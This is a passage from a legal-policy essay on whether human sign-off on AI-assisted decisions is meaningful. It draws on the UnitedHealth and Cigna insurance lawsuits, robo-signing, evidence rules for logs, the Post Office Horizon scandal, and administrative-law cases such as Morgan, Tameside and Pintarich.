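The case for lifting the safeguards when a reviewer is meaningfully involved is reasonable, but it assumes that reviewers catch a good share of the errors, and an organisation does not have to show this before the safeguards fall away. The ICO considers that meaningful involvement "can work as its own safeguard", provided that it covers every candidate, not only the high scorers. Also, if organisations owed the same safeguards with or without a reviewer, some would stop paying for reviewers.

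The British reform has reduced the incentive to fake human review. Under the old Article 22, a sham reviewer could make an unlawful system look lawful. A bank may now automate most lending decisions openly if it provides the required safeguards, so faking review would only let it avoid those safeguards. The old incentive remains for decisions that use health data or other sensitive information, which are more tightly restricted.

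The AI Act largely avoids this problem. Oversight is one of the duties for a high-risk system, and adding an officer removes none of the others. The bank must tell the applicant that it used the system, even if the system only assisted a person. He can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that was based on its output and significantly affected him, whether Ruth or Dana signed it. The bank gains nothing under the Act by exaggerating what its officers do. Unfortunately, it also gains little by measuring how well they do it, since Article 26 requires the bank to assign suitable people but doesn't require them to achieve particular results.

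The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to move British law in the same direction. After an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions, it concluded in its report of 14 September 2026 that the legal landscape is "patchy and confused", that people often do not know AI is affecting them, and that responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent harm. According to Crick, the committee also demands that reviewers form their own view, which is a stricter standard of independence than any of the three tests in the table.

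The committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights and due diligence duties for every company in the supply chain. Organisations whose AI significantly affects people would have to state when they use it and fully explain what for. Rijo describes this duty as depending on the system's effects, so a bank could not avoid it by having an officer click "approve". The government had until mid-November to respond, and the recommendations change nothing for applicants unless Parliament legislates.

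## What civil litigation can uncover

The refused applicant can sue the bank without waiting for a regulator. He could then demand its documents and data through disclosure. In the United States, where disclosure is called discovery, his lawyer could also question the bank's employees under oath before trial, in a deposition.

Two lawsuits against American health insurers show what civil litigation can uncover. In both, patients claim that software denied them cover, and the insurer replies that doctors made the decisions. Neither court has decided who is right.

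### A promise that clinicians would decide

In 2022 Gene Lokken, an elderly man from Wisconsin, went into hospital with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth insured him through a Medicare Advantage plan, a private version of the public insurance that mainly covers Americans over 65. In a lawsuit, his estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his follow-up care after about 19 days, and that it relied on nH Predict, software that estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility.

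The plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether any patient needed more care.

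The patients' main theory of damages also depends on the promise. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), their lawyers argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the premium included a review process they did not get. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which can block lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let it add this defence in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September.

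UnitedHealth denies that the software decides claims. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff at naviHealth, the subsidiary that does the reviews. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care, but only the medical directors, about 122 physicians, may deny it. The company maintains that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

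The coordinators use the software partly to help them set the date for checking whether a patient still needs care. A prediction could therefore affect a patient's cover even if no physician ever looks at it. If the software predicts 17 days and the coordinator schedules a check for day 17, a physician may consider ending cover earlier than they otherwise would have. UnitedHealth responds that coordinators set these dates using their own clinical judgement.

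### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first round of disclosure to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians when it denied care to the patients named in the lawsuit, but the court refused. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, then granted much of what the patients had requested.

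| What UnitedHealth must hand over | What it could prove |
|---|---|
| Policies and training material since January 2017, and the names of the trainers | Whether the company taught staff to treat the prediction as a target, and what changed when the software arrived |
| Documents on how nH Predict works and why its developers built it | Whether they meant it to replace physicians' judgement |
| Documents on buying naviHealth that concern this kind of care or the savings expected from it | Whether managers counted on more denials before any physician had seen the patients |
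| Performance reviews, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Whether staff could disagree with the software safely |
| The internal AI review board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | What the company knew about the software, and whether anyone checked how staff used it |
| Documents on government investigations into its use of AI for these claims | Whether it gave officials the same account as it gives the court |
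| Names and contact details of staff behind denials for 300 members of the proposed class | What reviewers saw, how long they had and whether they could say no |

The pay and performance records bear most directly on reviewers' independence. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, the patients' lawyers (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) allege that UnitedHealth judges coordinators by how closely they follow nH Predict and disciplines those who depart from it. UnitedHealth objected that coordinators never deny care, so their targets could not show what physicians relied on. The judge ordered it to produce the records anyway, but not the disciplinary files of every naviHealth employee. The company has also agreed to show that its medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they denied. That would rule out one kind of pressure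 on the directors, but it would not rule out their having a target for patients' average length of stay.

The records go back to 2017 because UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, and the patients want to compare the periods before and after. Riebel and colleagues cite a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and software in the same month, so the rise could come from stricter reviewers, the software or both, and only the internal records are likely to show which.

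The lawyers also allege that more than 80% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth disputes this for its own denials. Even if the figure is right, it is not an error rate for all denials, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

According to the patients' lawyers, UnitedHealth first said it had no "Responsible AI Board", then admitted it had one called the Artificial Intelligence Review Board. The company argued that breaking an internal policy would not breach a contract with patients, but the judge found the board's work directly relevant. A company that sets up such a board should therefore expect to show a court what the board did, including any warnings it ignored.

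UnitedHealth had offered to identify only the physicians who reviewed the named patients' claims. It objected that identifying everyone involved would mean naming thousands of current and former employees, so the judge limited disclosure to the staff behind denials for 300 people. Any of these employees could testify. If only one reviewer said she had no time to read files, that would prove little about her colleagues, but the same testimony from dozens would be hard to dismiss, provided that nobody picked the 300 to favor one side.

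The judge did not require UnitedHealth to produce the software's source code, its data or the medical guidelines behind it. That may matter little in this lawsuit, because the dispute is over whether clinicians made the decisions, and their testimony and targets should be better evidence of that than the code.

Discovery takes time. UnitedHealth's original deadline was 30 March, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that the company blamed the delay on the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years. In May the judge granted another short extension. The public may see little of the material. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* points out that documents disclosed in discovery are not publicly available.

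The judge did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, leaving that for later in the case. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, notes that the court has not certified a class, meaning it has not yet allowed the patients to sue on behalf of everyone in their position. The latest entry on the docket kept by Georgetown Law is a scheduling order of 18 September. A *Scheduling Order* (2026) from May set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027, but the court has since moved some deadlines.

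### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

In the other case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, the patients allege that over two months in 2022, doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures come from a March 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 requests would take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. Spread over two months, that is less than two and a half hours per working day for all the doctors together. Spending five minutes on each request would have taken them 25,000 hours.

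According to the complaint, Cigna's system let doctors reject requests in batches of hundreds or thousands, so the average of 1.2 seconds per request does not mean that a doctor looked at each one for that long. A doctor who spent ten minutes on a batch of 500 and rejected them all would have the same average. Review times are poor evidence of how carefully someone looked, but if this average is right, the doctors cannot have opened most of the patients' files.

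Cigna calls the figure inaccurate. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it says that the system, PxDx, checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna's coverage policies consider the procedure medically necessary. If it isn't, PxDx sends the claim to a medical director for "review and sign-off". The director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information, and can then approve the denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

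Cigna has a reasonable point about speed. If doctors have already decided which diagnoses justify a scan, comparing two codes is quick, and opening the patient's file may add nothing. But a diagnosis code can be wrong or incomplete, and an unusual patient may need a procedure that the policy does not list. One would want a doctor to review those cases. Cigna replies that its medical directors can and would reverse a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the procedure was necessary, but this leaves the patient to find the mistake.

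### "Pushes the button"

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the lawsuit continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (31 March 2025). Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for the benefits themselves. He allowed some patients to pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to run their health plans loyally and according to the plans' terms, and that it had violated California's unfair competition law.

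The plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had discretion to interpret this requirement and that its use of PxDx complied. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", finding that it conflicted with the plan's plain language.

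This ruling on sign-off is about as direct as any from an American court, but it concerns what the plan required. At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations about the doctors were true, so Cigna can still win if it proves that its doctors did consider each claim.

Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, lost the right to bring the claims about PxDx because there was no record that the system had handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that the company sends patients a separate letter whenever it denies an insurance claim through PxDx. She found no letters for these three. The patients believed that Cigna often concealed its use of the system, but they had no evidence of this, so the judge found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims.

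Our loan applicant could face the same problem. He may need some evidence that software handled his application before the bank has to open its records, and the bank holds most of that evidence. A legal duty to tell applicants when a system has scored them, like the one in the AI Act, would give him the evidence he needs.

By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers had questioned several of its employees under oath, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Only two of the six patients remained as plaintiffs. The two sides asked the judge to move the deadline for the patients' class certification motion from 15 to 29 October, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit against Cigna is under way in Connecticut, and lawyers in the two cases are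 sharing witnesses.

### Robo-signing

American courts have dealt with empty sign-offs before, in a scandal that involved no AI. In many states a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. Lenders usually proved the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who claimed personal knowledge of the loan. When defaults soared after the 2007 housing crash, some lenders had employees sign thousands of these statements without reading them, a practice the press called robo-signing.

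Lawyers exposed robo-signing, the mass signing of foreclosure affidavits without proper checks, largely by questioning the people who signed. In 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering in Maine, defended Nicolle Bradbury, who had fallen behind on her mortgage. The affidavit against her had been signed by Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC. When Cox took his deposition, Stephan admitted that he signed thousands of documents a month, checked little beyond the figures, and did not sign in front of the notary who certified his signature. Lawyers in Florida had obtained similar testimony from him some months earlier.

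The judge in Maine withdrew his ruling against Bradbury, found that GMAC had submitted the affidavit in bad faith and ordered it to pay her legal costs. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders soon halted foreclosures. In 2012 five of the biggest mortgage companies agreed with the federal government and 49 states to a settlement worth about $25 billion. The settlement also required employees to review the records before swearing to them, and an independent monitor tested whether the companies complied.

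Stephan signed his own name, so his signatures proved that he had signed, though not that he had reviewed anything. At DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, employees signed other people's names on an enormous scale, so its records didn't prove even that the named person had signed. DocX's founder, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty to fraud and received a five-year prison sentence in 2013.

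The oath made robo-signing much easier to punish. Stephan had sworn that he knew the facts, so his own testimony showed that the affidavit was false. A reviewer who has only clicked "approve" has not stated that she read anything. Even if a lawyer got her to admit that she hadn't, the lawyer would still have to find a rule or promise that the company broke. In the UnitedHealth and Cigna cases, the companies' policy documents contain such a promise, which is why they matter so much.

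Exposing an empty review does not necessarily change the outcome. Most borrowers in these cases had stopped paying, and lenders could often prepare a proper affidavit and start again. Borrowers who had lost their homes typically received less than $1,500 each from the 2012 settlement. If a court finds that nobody read our applicant's file, the bank may read it properly and refuse him again.

### How a log becomes evidence in America

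Suppose the applicant's case reaches trial in an American federal court, and the bank offers its log to prove that an officer read his file. The rule against hearsay generally keeps out statements that people made outside court if a party offers them as proof of what they assert. There is an exception for business records, in Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The bank has to show that:

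- somebody with knowledge made the entry, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time;
- the bank kept the record in the course of its regular business;
- making such records was its regular practice.

The bank can establish this with a witness who knows the system or with a written certificate. The applicant can still keep the record out of evidence if he shows that its source or the way the bank made it is untrustworthy.

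The exception covers the reasons an officer typed. American courts often do not apply the hearsay rule to entries that software makes automatically, such as the time of a click, because no person made a statement. The bank would then have to show that its system produces accurate results, and a certificate may again be enough.

An explanation written after the applicant complains is much harder to get admitted as evidence. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train driver gave a statement two days after a collision and died before the trial, where the railway offered the statement as a business record. The Supreme Court held it inadmissible because the main use of such reports was "in litigating, not in railroading". The bank's lawyers would face the same objection if they asked the officer to write up her reasons after the lawsuit had begun.

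The applicant can get the same log admitted more easily, because a company's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent uses them against it. If the bank's system normally records every document an officer opens but has no entry for the applicant's bank statements, he can also offer the missing entry under Rule 803(7) as evidence that nobody opened them.

Deleting the log would be risky once a company should expect a lawsuit, because it then has to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data. If it fails to do so and the data cannot be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the data, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable to the company. Routine deletion before anyone expects a lawsuit is usually lawful, though, and a company that kept logs only for the AI Act's general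 minimum of six months would have very little to give a court that wanted records from nine years ago.

American rule-makers have also proposed a new Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence. It would apply when a party offers, without an expert witness, machine output that would count as expert opinion if a person had given it. The judge would then have to check, as with a human expert, that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods reliably applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Public comment closed on 16 February 2026. Given the usual steps for changing the federal rules, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

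Rule 707 would matter if the bank offered the credit score itself to prove that the applicant was unlikely to repay. It would probably not affect the record of when the officer clicked, because that is a record of an event and not an opinion.

### The English presumption about computers

English civil courts readily admit computer records. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 removed the bar on hearsay in civil cases, and a business can usually prove its records with a signed certificate. Courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Prosecutors in criminal cases once had to prove that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999.

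The presumption saves parties from having to prove that a till or a clock works. It suits complex software less well, because a system can be right nearly every time and still be wrong about one account. The person who has to prove that error often cannot see the system's fault records.

The Post Office scandal involved an accounting system called Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office used from 1999. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. By 2015, British courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence.

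The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, over a shortfall of nearly £26,000. He blamed the computer, but he had signed the accounts it produced, and in 2007 the judge held that he therefore had to prove them wrong. He had no lawyer and no access to Fujitsu's internal records. He lost, and the costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

In a 2019 lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters, another judge examined how they came to accept such figures. Horizon had no on-screen option to dispute a shortfall, and subpostmasters had to accept the figure in some form before moving on to the next trading period. The judge refused to treat the signed accounts as settling sums that a subpostmaster had disputed. A bank whose officers can only click "approve" or "next case" should expect a similar response from a court.

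The subpostmasters' lawyers also obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. In December 2019 the judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing the presumption. The call covered only criminal proceedings, and a reform limited to those would not change the rule for a civil claim over a loan. Any reform would have to distinguish complex software from everyday devices, or prosecutors would again have to prove that every breathalyser works.

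The presumption can help either side. If the bank's log records that Dana had the case on her screen for eight seconds, the bank will need evidence of a fault before it can argue that the clock was wrong. If the log records that she opened a bank statement she never saw, the applicant will need that evidence. The obvious place to look is the software company's list of known faults. An English court can order a company outside the lawsuit to disclose documents if they are likely to matter and the court needs them to decide the case fairly.

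## How courts review official decisions that a person signed

Suppose the refused man had asked a council for housing instead of asking a bank for a loan. A court reviewing an official decision asks whether the official made it lawfully, which includes whether she had the power to decide and whether she answered the question the law required her to answer. It does not usually ask whether the decision was right or who should pay for the harm. If the decision was unlawful, the court will normally cancel it and send it back to the council, which may then refuse him again on better grounds.

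Courts often presume that officials did their duty unless someone shows otherwise, an advantage the bank lacks. The man will also usually see less evidence. American courts mostly judge an agency's decision on the papers it had when it decided. Judicial review in England does not normally involve the broad disclosure of a private lawsuit, though public authorities owe the court a duty of candour.

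### The Secretary and the stockyards

The American rules grew out of a dispute over the fees that agents could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The Secretary of Agriculture capped those fees in 1933, and the agents brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and knew of it only from talking to his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that the government had to answer this allegation, because the law required a hearing and, as Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary's order described the procedure he had followed, much as a sign-off does, but the Court did not accept that description as conclusive.

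The Secretary could hear a case without being in the room. Assistants could take and sift the evidence, provided that he considered it himself before he decided. By that standard, an official can probably work from an AI summary of a file, as she can from an assistant's. Accepting an AI's conclusion without looking at the evidence behind it is much closer to what the agents complained about.

The Secretary then had to explain how he had considered the case. He had read parts of the transcript, which ran to more than 10,000 pages, along with the agents' written arguments, and had discussed the case with his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the US Supreme Court struck down his order because the agents had never had a fair chance to learn and answer what the government was proposing, not because of how he had considered the case. The Court added that courts should not probe the Secretary's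 mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required.

Before the dispute returned to the Court in 1941, lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened. Courts do not question judges about how they reached their conclusions, and he thought agencies deserved the same respect.

American law therefore requires an official to consider the evidence, but normally stops the person affected from asking her whether she did. The restriction exists because the head of a large agency signs thousands of decisions and could spend the whole year testifying about them, but it also makes an empty review very hard to expose. Lawyers uncovered robo-signing by asking the signers what they had read, a question the *Morgan* cases discourage.

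### A road through a park

The rule against probing officials' minds works alongside the presumption of regularity, under which courts assume officials have properly done their duty unless clear evidence shows otherwise. The leading case on its limits is *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis. Federal law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, but he had not explained why he thought there was none.

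The Supreme Court applied the presumption to the Secretary's decision, but held that this did not protect it from a thorough review. It refused to rely on sworn statements that officials had written for the lawsuit, and told the trial court to examine the full record that had been before the Secretary. The Court also said that if an agency made formal findings when it decided, challengers need "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before they may question officials about their reasoning. If the agency made no such findings, the Court said, questioning the officials may be the only way to get an explanation.

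When an official writes proper reasons at the time of a decision, instead of only clicking "approve", those reasons support the decision and make it much harder for anyone to question her about it.

Challengers sometimes make the strong showing, usually with the government's own documents. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights, but the documents showed that he had wanted the question before he looked for a department to request it.

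*The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (4th edition; Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026) documents the kinds of government conduct since January 2025 that have led some American courts to stop granting the presumption.

### Whether a signed AI recommendation gets the same protection

Officials have long relied on other people's work. If judges will not ask how long the Secretary spent talking to his assistants, it is not obvious why they should ask how long a benefits officer looked at a score. The officer still decides, and the software is one more thing she consulted. If using it meant losing the presumption of regularity, officials could be deposed about any decision they made with the help of a computer.

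The presumption that an official did their job is a generalisation from experience. Trained officials usually do, so making the assumption saves time. But that experience comes from officials who worked with human staff, who know what the statute says and can answer questions about a recommendation. Experiments on how often reviewers accept wrong AI advice give a court some reason to doubt that the generalisation holds for officials who work with AI.

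The presumption concerns whether the official did her duty, so even at full strength it is not evidence that the software is accurate. It also does not supply reasons where an agency has given none. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that AI could make American agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

Courts should probably apply the presumption of regularity to a signed AI recommendation but make it fairly easy to rebut. They have traditionally been reluctant to look behind a signature, largely because doing so meant examining an official's thoughts. A log showing that nobody opened the file doesn't raise that problem, because a court can read it without making any official testify. It will be harder to settle whether such logs belong in the record the agency must produce, since an agency can argue that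 they only show how its staff worked.

### A signature that somebody else typed

A recent American case shows that a person's signature on an official notice does not prove that they wrote or sent it. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, an agency that funds scholarship. The notices carried the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Judge McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, found that his only part in sending them was letting others use his name. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had written the notices, typed his signature and sent them from addresses outside the agency.

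They had also used ChatGPT to choose many of the grants. A DOGE employee named Justin Fox pasted short descriptions of projects and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He did not define DEI or know how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. McDonald did not know that anyone had used AI. He objected that some of the reasons on the list made no sense, but told Fox in an email that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects".

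McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful, partly because DOGE had made the decisions without legal authority. She also found that they discriminated by viewpoint and by characteristics such as race and sex. In her view, the government could not blame the software for this, because an AI's classifications become the government's own once officials adopt them as part of an official action.

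The case was unusually easy to prove because there were emails, spreadsheets and testimony from everyone involved, and the acting chairman had written that the decision was not his. McMahon did not have to decide how carefully an official must review an AI recommendation when she does approve it herself. An official who had eight seconds per case but acted within her legal powers would be in a much stronger position than McDonald.

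### The English duty to inquire

English courts have a test that depends less on what the official was thinking. It comes from *Tameside*, a 1976 case reported in 1977. Huq (2026) explains the facts in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a post on the UK Constitutional Law Association's blog. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. It had little time, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State considered the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to go ahead with the comprehensive schools its predecessor had agreed to.

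Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the correct question to himself and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The correct question was whether the difficulties of the selection procedure made it unreasonable for the council to go on, not whether the procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them, and he lost the case.

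An official can therefore act unlawfully even if she considers the papers she has honestly, attentively and thoroughly, because an essential paper was missing. This makes the duty promising for AI cases, since an applicant need only prove that the officer lacked something she plainly needed, without having to prove that she was inattentive.

However, the duty is limited. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into and how far. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, and the missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it. Lawyers call this the *Wednesbury* standard. It isn't enough that further inquiry would have been sensible. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal put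 somewhat more emphasis on the need for information, reaffirming that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information.

### Inquiring into the software

Britain's statutory safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved, even if an AI heavily influenced the result. Huq argues that the duty to inquire still applies in those cases, and that it covers the AI system as well as the facts of the case. The authority should find out whether the tool addresses the legal question, how often it is wrong, and for whom. How much the authority must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the tool.

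His example is homelessness. An English council owes its main housing duty only to some homeless people, including those who are "vulnerable" for reasons such as mental illness. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, "vulnerable" has meant significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person would be if made homeless.

A council might buy a tool that gives each applicant a vulnerability score, which the provider has trained on the council's past decisions. The score predicts whether earlier officers would have accepted a similar applicant, which is a different question from the one in the statute. If those officers were too strict, the tool will be too. It may also give weight to things that predict acceptance but have no bearing on vulnerability, such as an old address. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, lists this reliance on correlation instead of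 causation among the challenges that algorithms raise for administrative law. An officer who treats a low score as the answer makes the same kind of mistake as the minister in *Tameside*.

The error rate can mislead her even if the score measures the right thing. Suppose the council tests the tool on 1,000 people who were in fact vulnerable, 100 of whom had a mental illness.

| | People tested | Wrongly scored as not vulnerable | Error rate |
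|---|---|---|---|
| With a mental illness | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| Without one | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

An officer who has heard only that the tool misses 5% of vulnerable people may reasonably rely on it. But if the applicant has schizophrenia, the miss rate is 32%, and an officer who knew that would be foolish not to read his doctor's letter. She cannot run this test herself, but the council can run it once, or make the provider do so, and give every officer the results.

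Real tools may be less crude than this one. MHCLG Digital's *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026) describes the AI Case Workspace, a prototype built by the British housing ministry. It drafts a housing plan from the officer's conversation with the applicant, answers questions about the case and finds similar cases. Officers remain responsible for reviewing and approving everything. Because the tool does not score anyone, it is less likely to answer the wrong legal question. But a draft that left out what the applicant said about his illness could still mislead the officer, so a council would want to know how often that happens. The risk is greater when an applicant asks for a review, because the law then requires an officer to reconsider the case actively and independently, according to Local Government Lawyer.

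Some existing law supports Huq. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. It did so even though the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential and officers looked at every match before acting on it. This part of the ruling rested on the equality duty, a separate statutory duty on public bodies, so it does not settle what *Tameside* requires. But it shows that English judges will expect an authority to ask whether a tool makes more errors for some groups than for others. *AI in local decision making*, a guide by the law firm Browne Jacobson, already cites *Tameside* when warning councils about relying on inputs whose origin, relevance or quality they cannot explain.

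### Whether the standard should be stricter

The administrative lawyer Paul Craig, whose textbook Huq discusses, argues that the duty to inquire should be more demanding wherever AI contributes significantly to a decision. He questions whether the *Wednesbury* standard is enough and suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the present standard can already achieve this, because what an authority needs to know depends on the circumstances. If an authority relies heavily on a tool, information about the tool's reliability may become central to a rational decision.

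The two standards would often lead to the same result, but the choice between them matters when a council made only limited checks on its software. Suppose it asked the provider for an accuracy figure, was told "95%", and asked nothing more. Under the existing standard, the applicant has to show that no reasonable council would have stopped there, which is harder to show the less councils generally test their software. Under a stricter standard, the judge could decide for herself whether 95% was enough to go on when the applicant might end up sleeping in the street.

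*The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a 2025 ruling that the Home Secretary has a more demanding duty of inquiry than previously thought when she detains people under immigration powers despite initial evidence of severe mental illness. Huq could say that the ordinary duty became more demanding because the stakes were high, while Craig could say that the courts already apply a stricter duty when liberty is at risk and should be open about it.

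Huq's version has the advantage that a judge could adopt it immediately, but Craig's would protect applicants better while testing remains rare. Under both versions, the applicant has to bring a case. According to Mondaq's *AI and public law*, the Law Commission acknowledges that judicial review may not be well suited to scrutinising automated decisions and has announced a project on the subject.

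### Whether a decision needs a mind

An Australian case raises the possibility that a letter an official sends without thinking is not a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An official typed details into a template, and the computer produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, inclusive of interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

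Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington (2018), in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but ruled against him two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses it. The official had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Nobody had reached a conclusion on the interest, so there was no decision. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought the situation was unlikely to arise often.

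Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the idea that a decision involves human thought might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because agencies already made decisions in bulk by computer. In his view, a court should look at whether an authorised official did something, within the agency's normal practice, that people outside the agency would take for a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown a letter because it differed from what its official thought. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare.

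Kerr's argument is stronger from the standpoint of anyone who receives a letter from the government. The majority's test lets an agency use its own inattention as an excuse, based on evidence from its own employee. This is nearly the reverse of the *Morgan* rule, which stops the citizen from asking what the official was thinking. But Pintarich's application to appeal to Australia's High Court failed, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, and the tax office reads the ruling as requiring a mental process.

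The test could occasionally help an applicant. If an officer approves a batch of refusals without looking at any of them, a refused applicant might argue that nobody has decided his case and that the authority still has to. He would probably lose, because the officer at least meant to refuse everyone in the batch, whereas the tax official had not meant to say anything about the interest. The majority did not say how much thought a decision needs, and accepted that its test may not suit every kind of case. The applicant's argument would also put approvals at risk, because a letter granting a homeless family a flat might not be a decision either.

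### What the signed file would need

To defend an AI-assisted decision under all of these rules, a public body would need a file with quite different things in it.

| Test | What the file would have to contain |
|---|---|
| *Morgan*: the decider must consider the evidence | The evidence or a fair summary of it, and a log showing that the official who signed had it open before she decided |
| *Overton Park*: review on the record | Her reasons, written at the time and tied to the words of the statute, with the AI output as she saw it |
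| Legal authority, as in the humanities grants case | The law or delegation that lets her decide, and signs that she could refuse the recommendation and knew an AI had made it |
| *Tameside*: reasonable inquiry | The legal question, the facts she gathered to answer it, and how she followed up any obvious gap |
| Huq: inquiry into the tool | What the tool predicts, how this differs from the legal question, and its error rates for different groups |
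| Craig: a stricter standard | The same, with an explanation of why the testing was enough for what the applicant stood to lose |
| *Pintarich*: a conclusion and an act | A note of what she concluded on this application, and a letter that matches it |

The authority can prepare the material on the tool once, attach it to every file and update it when the software changes, but the official has to give her own reasons for each case. If she has only eight seconds, the file will not contain those reasons.

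## Who pays under present liability rules

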